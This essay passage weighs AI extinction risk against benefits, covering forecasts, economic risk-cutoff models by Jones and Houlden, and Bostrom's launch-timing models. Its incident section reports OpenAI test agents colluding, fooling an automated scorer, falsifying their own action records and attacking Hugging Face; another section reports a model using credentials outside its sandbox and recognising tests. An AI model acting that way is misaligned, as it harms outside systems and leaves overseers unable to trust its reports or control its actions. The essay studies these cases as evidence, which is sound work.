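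In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, one of the scenario's co-authors personally estimates a 20% chance of a great future with no slowdown, 50% with a crude ten-year slowdown and 95% with a well-run one. The remaining 80% with no slowdown includes extinction and loss of control, but also other futures that fall short of great, such as one where a few people seize power.

These numbers are one person's judgement, conditional on the scenario's assumptions. Writing out a scenario step by step lets readers criticise those assumptions, which a bare p(doom) doesn't. It can also make one path seem more likely than it is, because a detailed story is easier to imagine than futures nobody has written down.

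The research group EleutherAI has instead built a mathematical model of how uncooperative AI might spread. With the model's best-guess settings, about 25% of the work AI does ends up uncooperative. This is a share of AI labour, not a probability of disaster. More importantly, small changes to the settings produce a complete takeover in the model, so it can't support a precise estimate either.

### The July 2026 incident

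Until recently, evidence of AI systems defying their developers came mostly from small, artificial experiments. Then, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) issued a statement on 21 July and brought in three outside investigators. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days in total at OpenAI, which gave them more than a thousand full transcripts. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it could redact non-public information from their report.

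Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe how OpenAI agents came to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. Each was supposed to work alone, and some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found a way to exchange messages. About 1,200 agents joined in, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. Earlier accounts had put that number at one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

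The agents tried to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. More than 90% of the agents active on the message board during the main attack quickly joined in, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to deceive the scorer, not people.

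The agents only wanted a passing score and weren't trying to harm anyone, but their behaviour fits what alignment researchers have long warned about. They pursued their immediate goal, broke rules they understood, and became more capable by cooperating. The incident shows that a large group of agents can behave this way outside an artificial experiment, which sceptics could reasonably doubt before. Amodei later used it to argue for pacing.

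This incident can't be used to estimate how often such incidents happen. The 700 agents influenced one another, so their behavior is closer to one event than to 700 separate ones. A hacking test with impossible tasks is also an unusual setting, and one of the models was an internal model that Wijk and colleagues describe as highly persistent.

### Tests that the models may recognise

Developers also test for bad behaviour before they release a model. In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reports that the model used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment for testing software, in 3.1% of scenarios. The figure for an earlier model, Mythos 5, was 39%.

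That is a large improvement if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Anthropic says this is harder to predict because Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

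Such a model may get good results because it has better aims than its predecessor or because it has learned what testers look for, and researchers can't tell which from the score alone. They can try to find out by making tests more realistic, reading the model's reasoning or examining its internal workings, but these methods are all imperfect. UK AISI's earlier report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, argues that the quality of oversight will decide how far people can trust AI as it takes on longer tasks with more autonomy. A "low" rating is therefore some evidence about one model in 2026, but it can't be carried over to a superintelligence, which would presumably be better at recognising tests.

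### Why some people think disaster is nearly certain

Yudkowsky puts the chance of doom above 95%. He and Soares argue that developers train AI until its behaviour looks right, rather than writing goals into it, and that many different goals could produce the same behaviour during training. Nearly all goals are easier to achieve with more resources and without people who might switch the system off. A superintelligence with the wrong goal would therefore have a reason to take control, and by definition it would be better at planning than anyone trying to stop it.

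An advanced AI could destroy humanity without hating people. Bostrom argues that human beings are made of resources it could use and depend on many more. Altman once wrote that the more probable danger was an AI that "simply doesn't care about us much either way". Because such a failure would be final, developers have to get it right on the first system powerful enough to overpower humanity.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that, without any single AI taking over, people could gradually lose influence as the economy, culture and government each come to depend on them less. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Nielsen (2025) stresses that even perfectly obedient AI could help a cult or a government develop weapons that nobody can defend against.

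### Why others think it is very unlikely

Sceptics reply that extinction requires a long chain of events, and that humanity survives if any one of them fails to happen. AI would have to become vastly more capable than people, acquire dangerous aims, hide them from developers who are looking for them, and obtain the physical means to kill or subdue eight billion people spread over the whole planet. It would also have to overcome defenders with powerful AI of their own. People have survived plagues, world wars and ice ages, and no technology has yet come close to wiping them out.

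Some of the panel's forecasters thought that a smaller disaster would serve as a warning and lead governments to impose protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Nielsen, who is worried himself, thinks the best sceptical argument is that institutions usually deal with new dangers as they appear, as they did when they phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Present models are also more encouraging than older theories led people to expect, because they learn from human writing, understand what people mean, and mostly do what people ask.

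Both sides are multiplying probabilities, but different ones. If disaster takes five steps and each has a 60% chance given the ones before it, the risk is about 8%:

0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08

If humanity instead faces ten separate dangers and has a 90% chance of surviving each, the risk is about 65%:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a catastrophe would require many failures or only one. Most of the rest is about whether smaller incidents will serve as effective warnings. A sceptic can point to the July incident, which hurt few people and led to an independent investigation. A pessimist can answer that developers still released more capable models within months.

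Most informed estimates of the risk fall between about 1% and a few tens of per cent, and the surveys, models and tests don't narrow that range much. The evidence doesn't justify confidence at either extreme. Someone who puts the risk at 0.01% has to be nearly certain about a technology whose progress even the best forecasters have misjudged, while an estimate of 99% requires near certainty about the goals of systems that nobody has built.

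### Why the gain and the risk rise together

AI's benefits and dangers both depend on how capable it becomes, so the most hopeful estimate of the benefits is inconsistent with the most reassuring estimate of the dangers. Nielsen's example is quantum mechanics, which led to modern materials, electronics and much of molecular biology, but also helped lead to nuclear weapons. Similarly, an AI that understands biology well enough to cure most diseases also understands it well enough to design new ones, and one that can run a research programme for months without supervision can pursue a bad goal for just as long.

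The panel's forecasts fit this. By 2100, the risk is 2% in the slow future and 10% in the rapid one. Suppose someone thinks the two futures are equally likely. The average risk is then 6%:

0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%

If fusion breakthroughs and cures for most diseases come only with rapid progress, the risk to weigh against them is 10%, not that 6%. The 2% risk applies to a future in which AI is only a capable assistant and the gains are correspondingly smaller.

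In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave only a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of artificial general intelligence by 2030. Their 0.38% risk estimate may therefore be low partly because they expected weaker AI. Somebody who expects Amodei's compressed century would make the same mistake by adopting that estimate unchanged.

The panel's answers also offer little support for the hope that advanced AI would protect people from other dangers. In the rapid future, the median estimate for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 is 15%, which leaves about five percentage points for causes other than AI. The slow future also leaves about five points, since AI's 2% is roughly 30% of the total. Subtracting medians is crude, but if the experts expected rapid AI progress to prevent many wars and pandemics, the remainder should be noticeably smaller in the rapid future than in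 the slow one.

The link between AI's benefits and its risks can change. Forecasters on both sides said that rapid progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt, so the same capability might be less dangerous if it arrived more slowly. Better alignment methods would also lower the risk without reducing the benefits. Someone can consistently expect enormous benefits and little danger, but they need an argument that alignment is easy or that people will keep control without it. A low risk estimate from someone who expects AI to disappoint doesn't support that view, because that person doesn't expect the enormous benefits either.

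## Economic models: how much extinction risk a gain can justify

If the risk from advanced AI is somewhere between 1% and a few tens of per cent, how large a gain would justify running it? That depends on how people value extra consumption compared with staying alive, which economists have methods for measuring. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth, used those methods to calculate risk cutoffs for AI in a working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), and later published a revised version, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024). He wanted to find out which assumptions matter most, and he does not treat the cutoffs as precise.

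### Growth against danger

Suppose people can switch on an advanced AI for T years. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and each year carries a chance δ that the AI kills everyone. Then they switch it off and keep the higher consumption forever. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones has all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. If consumption starts at c₀, consumption afterwards and the chance of surviving to enjoy it are:

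c = c₀ × eᵍᵀ  and  S = e⁻ᵟᵀ

Let u(c) be the utility, or wellbeing, a person gets each year from consuming c, with death counting as zero. A planner who cares about everyone equally chooses the T that maximizes S × u(c).

One more year of AI brings a chance δ of losing u(c). It also raises consumption by g × c, and each extra unit of consumption adds u′(c), the marginal utility. The planner should therefore keep the AI running while δ × u(c) is smaller than g × c × u′(c), and stop when the two are equal. Rearranging gives the stopping rule:

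v(c) = u(c) ÷ (u′(c) × c) = g ÷ δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and gain less from another dollar.

To estimate v for the United States, Jones starts from the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people pay for small reductions in their risk of dying, divided by the expected number of deaths avoided. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, they spend $10 million and save one life on average. American regulators use roughly that figure. A 40-year-old might live for another 40 years, so each year is worth about $250,000. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

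Jones assumes that AI raises growth to 10% a year, five times the long-run American rate, and tries yearly extinction risks of 1% and 2%, which he says are "completely made up". At 1%, g ÷ δ is 10, so the planner runs the AI until v rises from 6 to 10. At 2%, g ÷ δ is 5, which is already below v, so the planner never switches the AI on.

How long v takes to reach 10 depends on γ, the parameter that sets how fast marginal utility falls. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3. Jones uses the standard formulas, counting average American consumption today as 1:

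u(c) = ū + ln c  if γ = 1

u(c) = ū + c¹⁻ᵞ ÷ (1 − γ)  if γ is above 1

The constant ū makes v equal 6 today. If γ is 1, v is 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 only when consumption is 55 times today's level. At 10% annual growth, this takes 40 years. The chance of extinction over those years is 1 − e⁻⁰·⁴, or about one in three. For comparison, American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870.

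If γ is 2, ū is 7 and v is 7c − 1, so v reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher than today. The planner therefore stops after 4.5 years, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction. If γ is 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, with a 2% chance.

### A one-time gamble

Jones's other model is closer to the choice that people actually argue about. All the danger comes at the moment of building the AI, and if humanity survives, faster growth continues forever. Without AI, consumption still grows by 2% a year. One person in 100 dies each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100, and the planner discounts the future by a further 1% a year after allowing for births. Together these make a discount rate of 2%. With γ at 2, total utility per person is:

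7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ (0.02 + g)

The first term, 350, is what people would get from unlimited consumption, and the other is what they lose by having less. Without AI, g is 2% and the total is 350 − 25 = 325. With AI, g is 10% and the total is 350 − 8.3 = 341.7. The planner should go ahead as long as the chance of survival multiplied by 341.7 exceeds 325, so the risk cutoff is:

1 − 325 ÷ 341.7 = 4.9%

Even if consumption became infinite at once, the total would rise only to 350 and the cutoff to 7.1%, because utility can never exceed 7 when γ is 2, and the average American is already at 6. Ordinary growth would close much of the remaining gap anyway. The future without AI is worth 325 out of a possible 350, so no amount of wealth can compensate for more than a 7.1% chance of extinction.

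When γ is 1 there is no ceiling, and infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that unappealing, and much of the economics literature also uses values above 1. His working paper gives these cutoffs:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

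The right-hand column shows the results if AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. The discount rate falls from 2% to 1.5%, because people are more likely to be alive to enjoy each future year. With γ at 2, the total becomes 7 ÷ 0.015 − 1 ÷ 0.115, or 458, and the cutoff rises to 29%. Nearly all of the increase comes from the longer lives, since the cutoff would be 26% with the death rate halved and growth still at 2%. The ceiling on utility doesn't limit the value of extra years. Jones describes longer life as "in the same units" as existential risk, and Bostrom's much higher cutoffs depend on the same fact.

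The result also holds for a selfish person who discounts the future by 1% a year and has a 1% chance of dying each year, because the sum is the same.

Jones's figures have since fallen. In slides from October 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025), he summarises the published version as giving a cutoff of 2% or less when γ is 2 or 3, and about 25% if AI halves mortality. A likely reason is that the revised model separates the rate at which individuals discount their own futures from the rate at which society discounts later generations, a change Tom Houlden (2024) describes in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, his summary of the work for non-economists. Later generations will be rich even without AI, so giving them more weight makes extra growth less valuable.

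*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds the same dependence on γ in a different model, where faster growth itself raises the yearly risk of extinction. A planner with γ above 1 tolerates very little existential risk, however fast the growth. If γ is 1 or below, the planner tolerates much more risk, and the amount rises with growth.

The ceiling is the most questionable part of this calculation. Houlden reports the economist Philip Trammell's objection that unlimited money can buy a better life today than it could 1,000 years ago, because there are more things to buy. If new products raise the ceiling, AI that invents them might raise it too. Raising it from 7 to 8 would increase the cutoff for 10% growth from 4.9% to 17%. The value of γ is also uncertain, and at 1.5 the same calculation gives a cutoff of about 10%.

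### What earlier fusion would justify

Jones's formula works for any rise in consumption, though he did not apply his model to fusion. The illustrative figures below assume a γ of 2 and no other economic growth.

Suppose fusion raised everyone's consumption by 5% from today onwards. Utility would go from 6 to 7 − 1 ÷ 1.05, which is 6.048, and the cutoff would be:

1 − 6 ÷ 6.048 = 0.8%

If AI only brings fusion forward by ten years, the cutoff drops to 0.14%, because at a 2% discount rate the extra consumption in those ten years is worth 18% as much as having it forever.

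The energy models suggest a much smaller rise than 5%. In the MIT study by Armstrong and colleagues, fusion adds 0.4% to world consumption in the main case and 0.9% if plants are cheaper. Almost free energy would save at most roughly 5 to 10% of world output, which corresponds to the larger numbers in this table.

| Rise in consumption | Cutoff for having it from now on | For having it 15 years earlier | For having it five years earlier |
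|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.017% | 0.006% |
| 0.9% | 0.15% | 0.038% | 0.014% |
| 5% | 0.8% | 0.20% | 0.07% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.39% | 0.14% |

In the main MIT case, getting fusion 15 years earlier justifies an extinction risk of about 1 in 6,000. Superforecasters put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, which is 22 times as high, though it is among the lowest estimates from any group. Only almost-free energy, at the top of its range and 15 years early, would justify a risk of that size.

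Even these cutoffs overstate the extinction risk that fusion could justify. They count the whole gain from the first day, although fusion is still a small industry in 2050 in the MIT study. They also leave out ordinary economic growth, which would make people richer by then and the saving less important to them. And they assume that advanced AI is certain to deliver the 15 years.

The choice of γ hardly matters here, although it greatly changes Jones's results. For a small gain, the cutoff is roughly the gain divided by v, so a gain of 0.4% and a v of 6 give a cutoff of about 0.07% whether γ is 1 or 2. Anyone who wants to justify a risk of several per cent with fusion has to argue that fusion is worth far more than the energy models imply, or that people value their lives far less than they appear to.

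Medical gains can justify much more risk than fusion on the same terms. Suppose the death rate would halve in 15 years without advanced AI but halves immediately with it, and consumption grows by 2% a year either way. The cutoff is then 6.5%, well over 100 times the cutoff for fusion in either MIT case. It is still far below Jones's 29%, because Jones assumes that people would never gain the longer lives without AI. If AI also raised growth to 10%, the cutoff would be about 11%.

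This doesn't make 1 in 6,000 the right cutoff for advanced AI as a whole. An AI that could speed up fusion would presumably speed up many other things too. Jones's 10% growth is meant to include them all, and fusion contributes very little of it.

### Paying to reduce the risk

The cutoffs treat the risk as fixed. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) instead assumes that companies will build advanced AI and calculates how much it is worth spending to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person.

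That would be the right amount to pay only if the money removed the whole risk. If s is the share of income that people spend on safety, the best choice satisfies:

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk that remains, and V is the value of the rest of a person's life, about 180 years of consumption. With low guesses for η and δ, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%.

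Jones then solves a fuller version. His main case assumes a 1% risk of extinction in ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part. The best plan is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, the best share falls to 5.9%. These results assume that people care only about themselves. If they also value one future generation the size of the present one, the best share in the main case rises to 29.5%.

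Because nobody knows the true values, Jones ran 10 million simulations with the risk anywhere from 0 to 2%. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of output. In about a third of the simulations, it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. When he allowed the risk to be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

The weakest part of the calculation is the effectiveness of safety spending, which nobody has measured. Still, the recommended amounts are so large that companies and governments would be spending too little even if the estimate of effectiveness were far off. Jones told Gilson (2026) that spending at least 1% of American output, more than $310 billion a year, would be justified. The United States made a comparable sacrifice during the COVID pandemic, when it lost about 4% of its output while responding to a disease with a mortality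 rate of about 0.3%.

This spending, at one per cent of output, would be more than twice what fusion adds to the world economy in the main MIT case. If cheaper energy were the only benefit of advanced AI, it would not pay for the safety work.

### Growth without AI, and the value of waiting

In Jones's stop-or-continue model, the economy doesn't grow while the AI is off. Houlden changed the model so that the economy grows by 2% a year without the AI, which means that switching it off gives up less growth. With γ just above 1, 10% growth and a yearly risk of 1%, the optimal length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15.

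With γ at 2, there can be no case for running AI at all. On the scale of the one-time gamble, the future without AI is worth 325, which is 25 less than it would be worth with unlimited consumption. A year of AI adds about 8% to consumption beyond ordinary growth, which removes about 8% of that 25, a gain of 2. It also carries a 1% risk of losing the 325, an expected loss of 3.25. The planner here therefore accepts no extinction risk, while Jones's original planner accepted a 4% chance of extinction with the same growth, risk and γ.

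Houlden also asked whether delaying AI would raise welfare. In one exercise, AI raises growth to 30% a year, and a six-month pause lets researchers cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raises welfare only if γ is fairly low and either the planner discounts the future slowly or the risk falls to 0.9%. At best, it raises the value of the future by about 3%. In the other cases, it does slightly more harm than good because it delays growth and reduces the risk only a little.

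He then let the planner choose how long to pause, with the risk falling by 10% or 20% each year. At the slower rate, a five-year pause cuts a 1% yearly risk to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause cuts it to 0.27%. His original results suggested that a pause was worthwhile only if the risk fell quickly and either γ or the discount rate was low.

In August 2025, Houlden announced that the code behind these last results had an error: it searched for the best plan only near its starting point and missed better ones further away. With the corrected code, pausing is the best choice in cases where his table had shown no pause. This weakens his original conclusion, though he had already warned readers not to take the model's numbers too literally.

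Some economists think faster growth can make the world safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggest that the world may be passing through a "time of perils", advanced enough to be in danger but not yet rich enough to spend much on protection. Faster growth would shorten this period. According to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), accelerating technology "can hasten the arrival of safety". This argument holds if safety comes from wealth or from the same research that creates the danger, but if safety depends mainly on years of careful testing, faster growth leaves less time for it.

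### When the growth arrives

Jones has since become more cautious about the timing of the benefits. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), he compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. The weak links are bottlenecks like those in fusion, and large gains require automating nearly all of them. He expects AI to add only modestly to growth in the medium term, and *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) reaches the same conclusion.

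If the danger still comes at the start but growth stays at 2% for 20 years before rising to 10%, the cutoff falls from 4.9% to 2.3%. The danger may well come first, because the weak links that hold back the benefits could make harm easier. Jones gives the example of an AI that is superhuman at software engineering, which can't transform the whole economy but which a criminal could use to break into the financial system or a virology laboratory.

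### What death and extinction count for

Setting the utility of death at zero is harmless by itself, since shifting every utility by the same amount would not change the results. The substantive assumption is that life is worth six years of consumption, and the evidence for that comes from people's choices about tiny risks. Someone who accepts an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death for $1,000 would not necessarily accept a 1 in 20 chance for $500,000.

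An existential catastrophe could also leave people alive but permanently without control. If their lives were half as good as they would have been without AI, the 4.9% cutoff would rise to 9.3%. If the outcome were as bad as present life is good, the cutoff would fall to 2.5%.

Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population. Either way, each person has a 10% chance of dying. He acknowledges that many people feel extinction is worse, and treating it as worse would lower the cutoffs. If a tenth of the population died, the other nine-tenths would be left to rebuild and have children. The model counts people not yet born, but its 2% discount rate gives little weight to anyone living centuries from now.

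Discounting the future less can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on what AI delivers. Jones lowered the yearly rate by 1.45 percentage points, to 0.55% without AI. With γ at 2, the cutoff for infinite consumption alone fell from 7.1% to 3.1%, because a longer future was at stake. When AI also halved the death rate, the cutoff rose from 30% to 91%, partly because he kept the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths made the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%.

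### Rich and poor

People with less money gain more from growth. With γ at 2 and 10% growth, the cutoff for extinction risk is 10% for someone who consumes half as much as the average American and 2.4% for someone who consumes twice the average. In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones suggests that poorer countries might therefore be more willing than rich ones to accept the risk.

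The formula gives implausible results for the very poor, however. With γ at 2, utility is 7 − 1 ÷ c, which is negative for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. Billions of people live on less than that, and they plainly don't regard their lives as worse than death. With γ at 1, utility is negative only below about $100 a year, but the risk cutoffs are then the very high ones. The model is therefore a poor guide to how much risk most of the world should accept.

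It also applies the same growth to everyone, but the owners of AI companies and the countries that host them could receive most of the new wealth, while everyone would share the danger of extinction. A farmer in Malawi who gets no extra income from AI has a cutoff of zero, unless AI also brings medicine that reaches Malawi. Fusion would probably help poor households later than rich ones, because the first plants will be expensive and the countries preparing to build them include the United States, Britain and China.

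### Who makes the choice

Jones's planner decides for the whole world and can choose never to build, but nobody is in that position. Jones points out that entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person. Someone with a γ of 1 would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction under conditions where someone with a γ of 2 would accept 4%, and the person running an AI company may be the one with a γ of 1.

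Even cautious developers have a reason to continue. Jones describes their situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. A laboratory that slows down gives up money and influence but reduces the total risk only a little, because the others carry on. If it thinks it is more careful than the others, it may even believe that racing makes everyone safer. So five laboratories could each act reasonably, by their own estimates, and together impose a risk far above the cutoff any of them would choose for the world.

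Jones suggests taxing the chips used to train AI and spending the money on safety research, or controlling advanced AI through international agreements like those for nuclear weapons. He is not sure the comparison holds, because only a few governments could start a nuclear war during the Cold War, and he doubts that anyone could prevent disaster if eight billion people had that power.

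## Life-expectancy models: the case for accepting high risk

In Jones's models, AI that halved the death rate justified far more risk than AI that only made people richer. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, who did much to make existential risk an academic subject, asks when people alive today should want superintelligence if they care about how long and how well they live. He finds that an early launch is often best for them, even at a risk of extinction that most people would find appalling. The economics blog Marginal Revolution posted his abstract in February (*Optimal timing for superintelligence*, 2026).

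### The surgery comparison

Some critics of AI compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom rejects the comparison because someone who refuses to play walks away healthy, while humanity already loses about 170,000 people a day to disease, ageing and other causes. Bostrom also answers Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by arguing that everyone also dies if nobody builds it.

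He prefers the analogy of a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation, the patient might live several more months, with a small but growing chance of dying each day. An operation puts much of the danger into a single day, but it offers many healthier years if it succeeds. The right choice depends on the odds, how much the patient values later years, and whether a better surgeon is likely to turn up soon.

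The comparison to a heart operation rightly treats doing nothing as dangerous, but it differs from the decision about AI in two ways. The heart patient has months to live, while the average person has decades. And the patient's children survive a failed operation, but a failure with advanced AI could kill them too.

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves the impersonal view, which also counts people who may come to exist, for later work. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" matters, such as aliens, digital minds and the idea that we live in a simulation.

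### The go/no-go rule

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left, which is roughly world life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, medicine cures ageing, and everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, so they would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when:

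(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. More generally, if people have L₀ years left without superintelligence and L₁ with it, and the quality of those years is q₀ and q₁, the risk cutoff is:

1 − (q₀ × L₀) ÷ (q₁ × L₁)

Nearly all of the 97% comes from the cure for ageing. In the table, the rows for 60 and 1,400 years are Bostrom's, and the others are illustrations using his formula.

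| Gain | Average years left | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaner air that adds half a year | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| Treatments that add three years | 43 | 7% |
| Better medicine, but people still age | 60 | 33% |
| Twice as many years left | 80 | 50% |
| A cure for ageing | 1,400 | 97% |

Fusion belongs near the top of the table. It would lengthen lives mainly by cleaning the air as it replaced coal, and other clean power stations can do that too.

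Under this rule, the acceptable risk stays high even if a cure is unlikely. Suppose superintelligence had only a one in ten chance of curing ageing and otherwise added nothing. The average would still be 176 years and the cutoff 77%, because 1,400 years is so long. If slow clinical trials made people wait 15 years after the launch for treatment, the cutoff would fall only to 96%.

Whether people could get the cure another way matters much more. If ordinary research would cure ageing in 30 years, about half the people in the model would live to benefit, and the cutoff would fall to 51%. Bostrom accepts that such a breakthrough would be a reason to wait much longer for superintelligence, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is. In the paper's online discussion, one reader called this "a glaring omission".

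### When to stop waiting

Few people propose never building superintelligence, so Bostrom's main models are about when to launch it. Waiting gives researchers time to make the launch safer, but people keep dying in the meantime.

Let h be the share of people who die each year without superintelligence. He sets it at 1 ÷ 40, or 2.5%, so that the average person has 40 years left. Let p be the chance that a launch at time t kills everyone. It starts at p₀ and shrinks at a steady rate r:

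p = p₀ × e⁻ʳᵗ

The average number of years that people can expect is then:

(1 − e⁻ʰᵗ) ÷ h + e⁻ʰᵗ × (1 − p) × 1,400

The part before the plus sign is the life that people get before the launch. The rest is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years. The total is highest when:

r × p = h × (1 − p) − 1 ÷ 1,400

Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the safety work done in that year would lower the risk by more than the loss from delay. That loss is the share of people who would die during the year and so miss a successful launch, minus a small amount for the ordinary life that people enjoy while they wait.

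This is a version of a condition from *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021). In that model, the best time to launch is when the yearly percentage growth in the chance of a safe launch has fallen to the level of the yearly background risk. Binder's background risk consists of other threats to civilisation, such as engineered pandemics, which a superintelligence might prevent. Bostrom's is each person's own death, which is far more likely in any given year, so his planner has much more reason to launch early. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warned that selfish actors would accept more risk, so giving them better safety techniques might not always reduce existential risk. Making a launch somewhat safer could tempt them to go ahead when they would otherwise have held back.

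The table gives Bostrom's best delays for different starting risks. The last column, derived from his formula, shows how far the risk must fall before the planner launches.

| Yearly fall in the risk | From 5% | From 20% | From 50% | From 80% | From 95% | Launch below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay | 97% |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years | 31.4 years | 69% |
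| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years | 1.0% |

(For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the paper prints 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4.)

The planner waits longest when the starting risk is high and safety progress is neither fast nor very slow. If progress is fast, the work is soon done, and if it is very slow, waiting is pointless. The risk at launch is often still alarming. When safety work cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year, a planner who starts at a 50% risk waits more than nine years and then launches with a 19% chance of killing everyone.

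### How many people a delay would cost

The model exaggerates the cost of a short delay. A constant death rate of 2.5% means that more than 200 million of the world's 8.3 billion people would die in the first year. But 170,000 deaths a day come to 62 million a year, or about 0.75%. Most people are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now, so a steady rate with the right average puts far too many deaths in the early years. (For delays of many decades, the error runs the other way.)

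With a more realistic rate of 0.9%, allowing for the aging of today's population, the planner would launch at a risk of about 7% instead of 19%. If the risk started at 20% and fell by 10% a year, the best delay would be about ten years instead of eight months.

The same conclusion follows without the model. Even people who care only about the living should accept a year's delay if it cuts the risk of extinction by a full percentage point, because that cut prevents 83 million deaths on average and the delay leads to at most 62 million. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, Bostrom's moral view supports pacing.

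### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom also tries a discount rate of 3% a year, which makes most of the 1,400 years count for little. The go/no-go cutoff drops from 97% to 44%, or to 32% at a 5% discount rate. Discounting also lengthens the best delay, which rises from eight months to 2.6 years if the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year.

Life after a successful launch might also be better, which is a reason to hurry. If it were twice as good, the cutoff at a 3% discount rate would go back up to 72%. But if safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the planner should still wait whenever the risk is above 34%, however good the future might be, because waiting improves the chance of reaching it. If life after launch would be much better, discounting becomes a reason to launch sooner, since an impatient person wants the better life now.

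People may also value the first extra decades more than the later centuries. Few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Bostrom models this with the kind of formula economists use for consumption, setting γ at 0.26 based on health research. By itself, this lowers the 97% only to 93%. Combined with the 3% discount rate and a life twice as good, it gives a delay of 1.1 years for a starting risk of 20% and 8.4 years for 50%, again assuming that safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year.

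A γ of 0.26 looks too low for gambles this large. Someone with that value would refuse the coin toss but accept a 40% chance of death in return for doubling their remaining years. It's hard to imagine many healthy 30-year-olds doing that.

### Old and young, rich and poor

Someone with little time left has less to lose from a failed launch and less time to wait for a safer one. In Bostrom's formula, if safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, a person with ten years left should want to launch once the risk is below 48%, while a person with 70 years left should wait until it is about 11%. The formula treats each person's yearly risk of death as constant, so 11% is probably still too high for the younger person.

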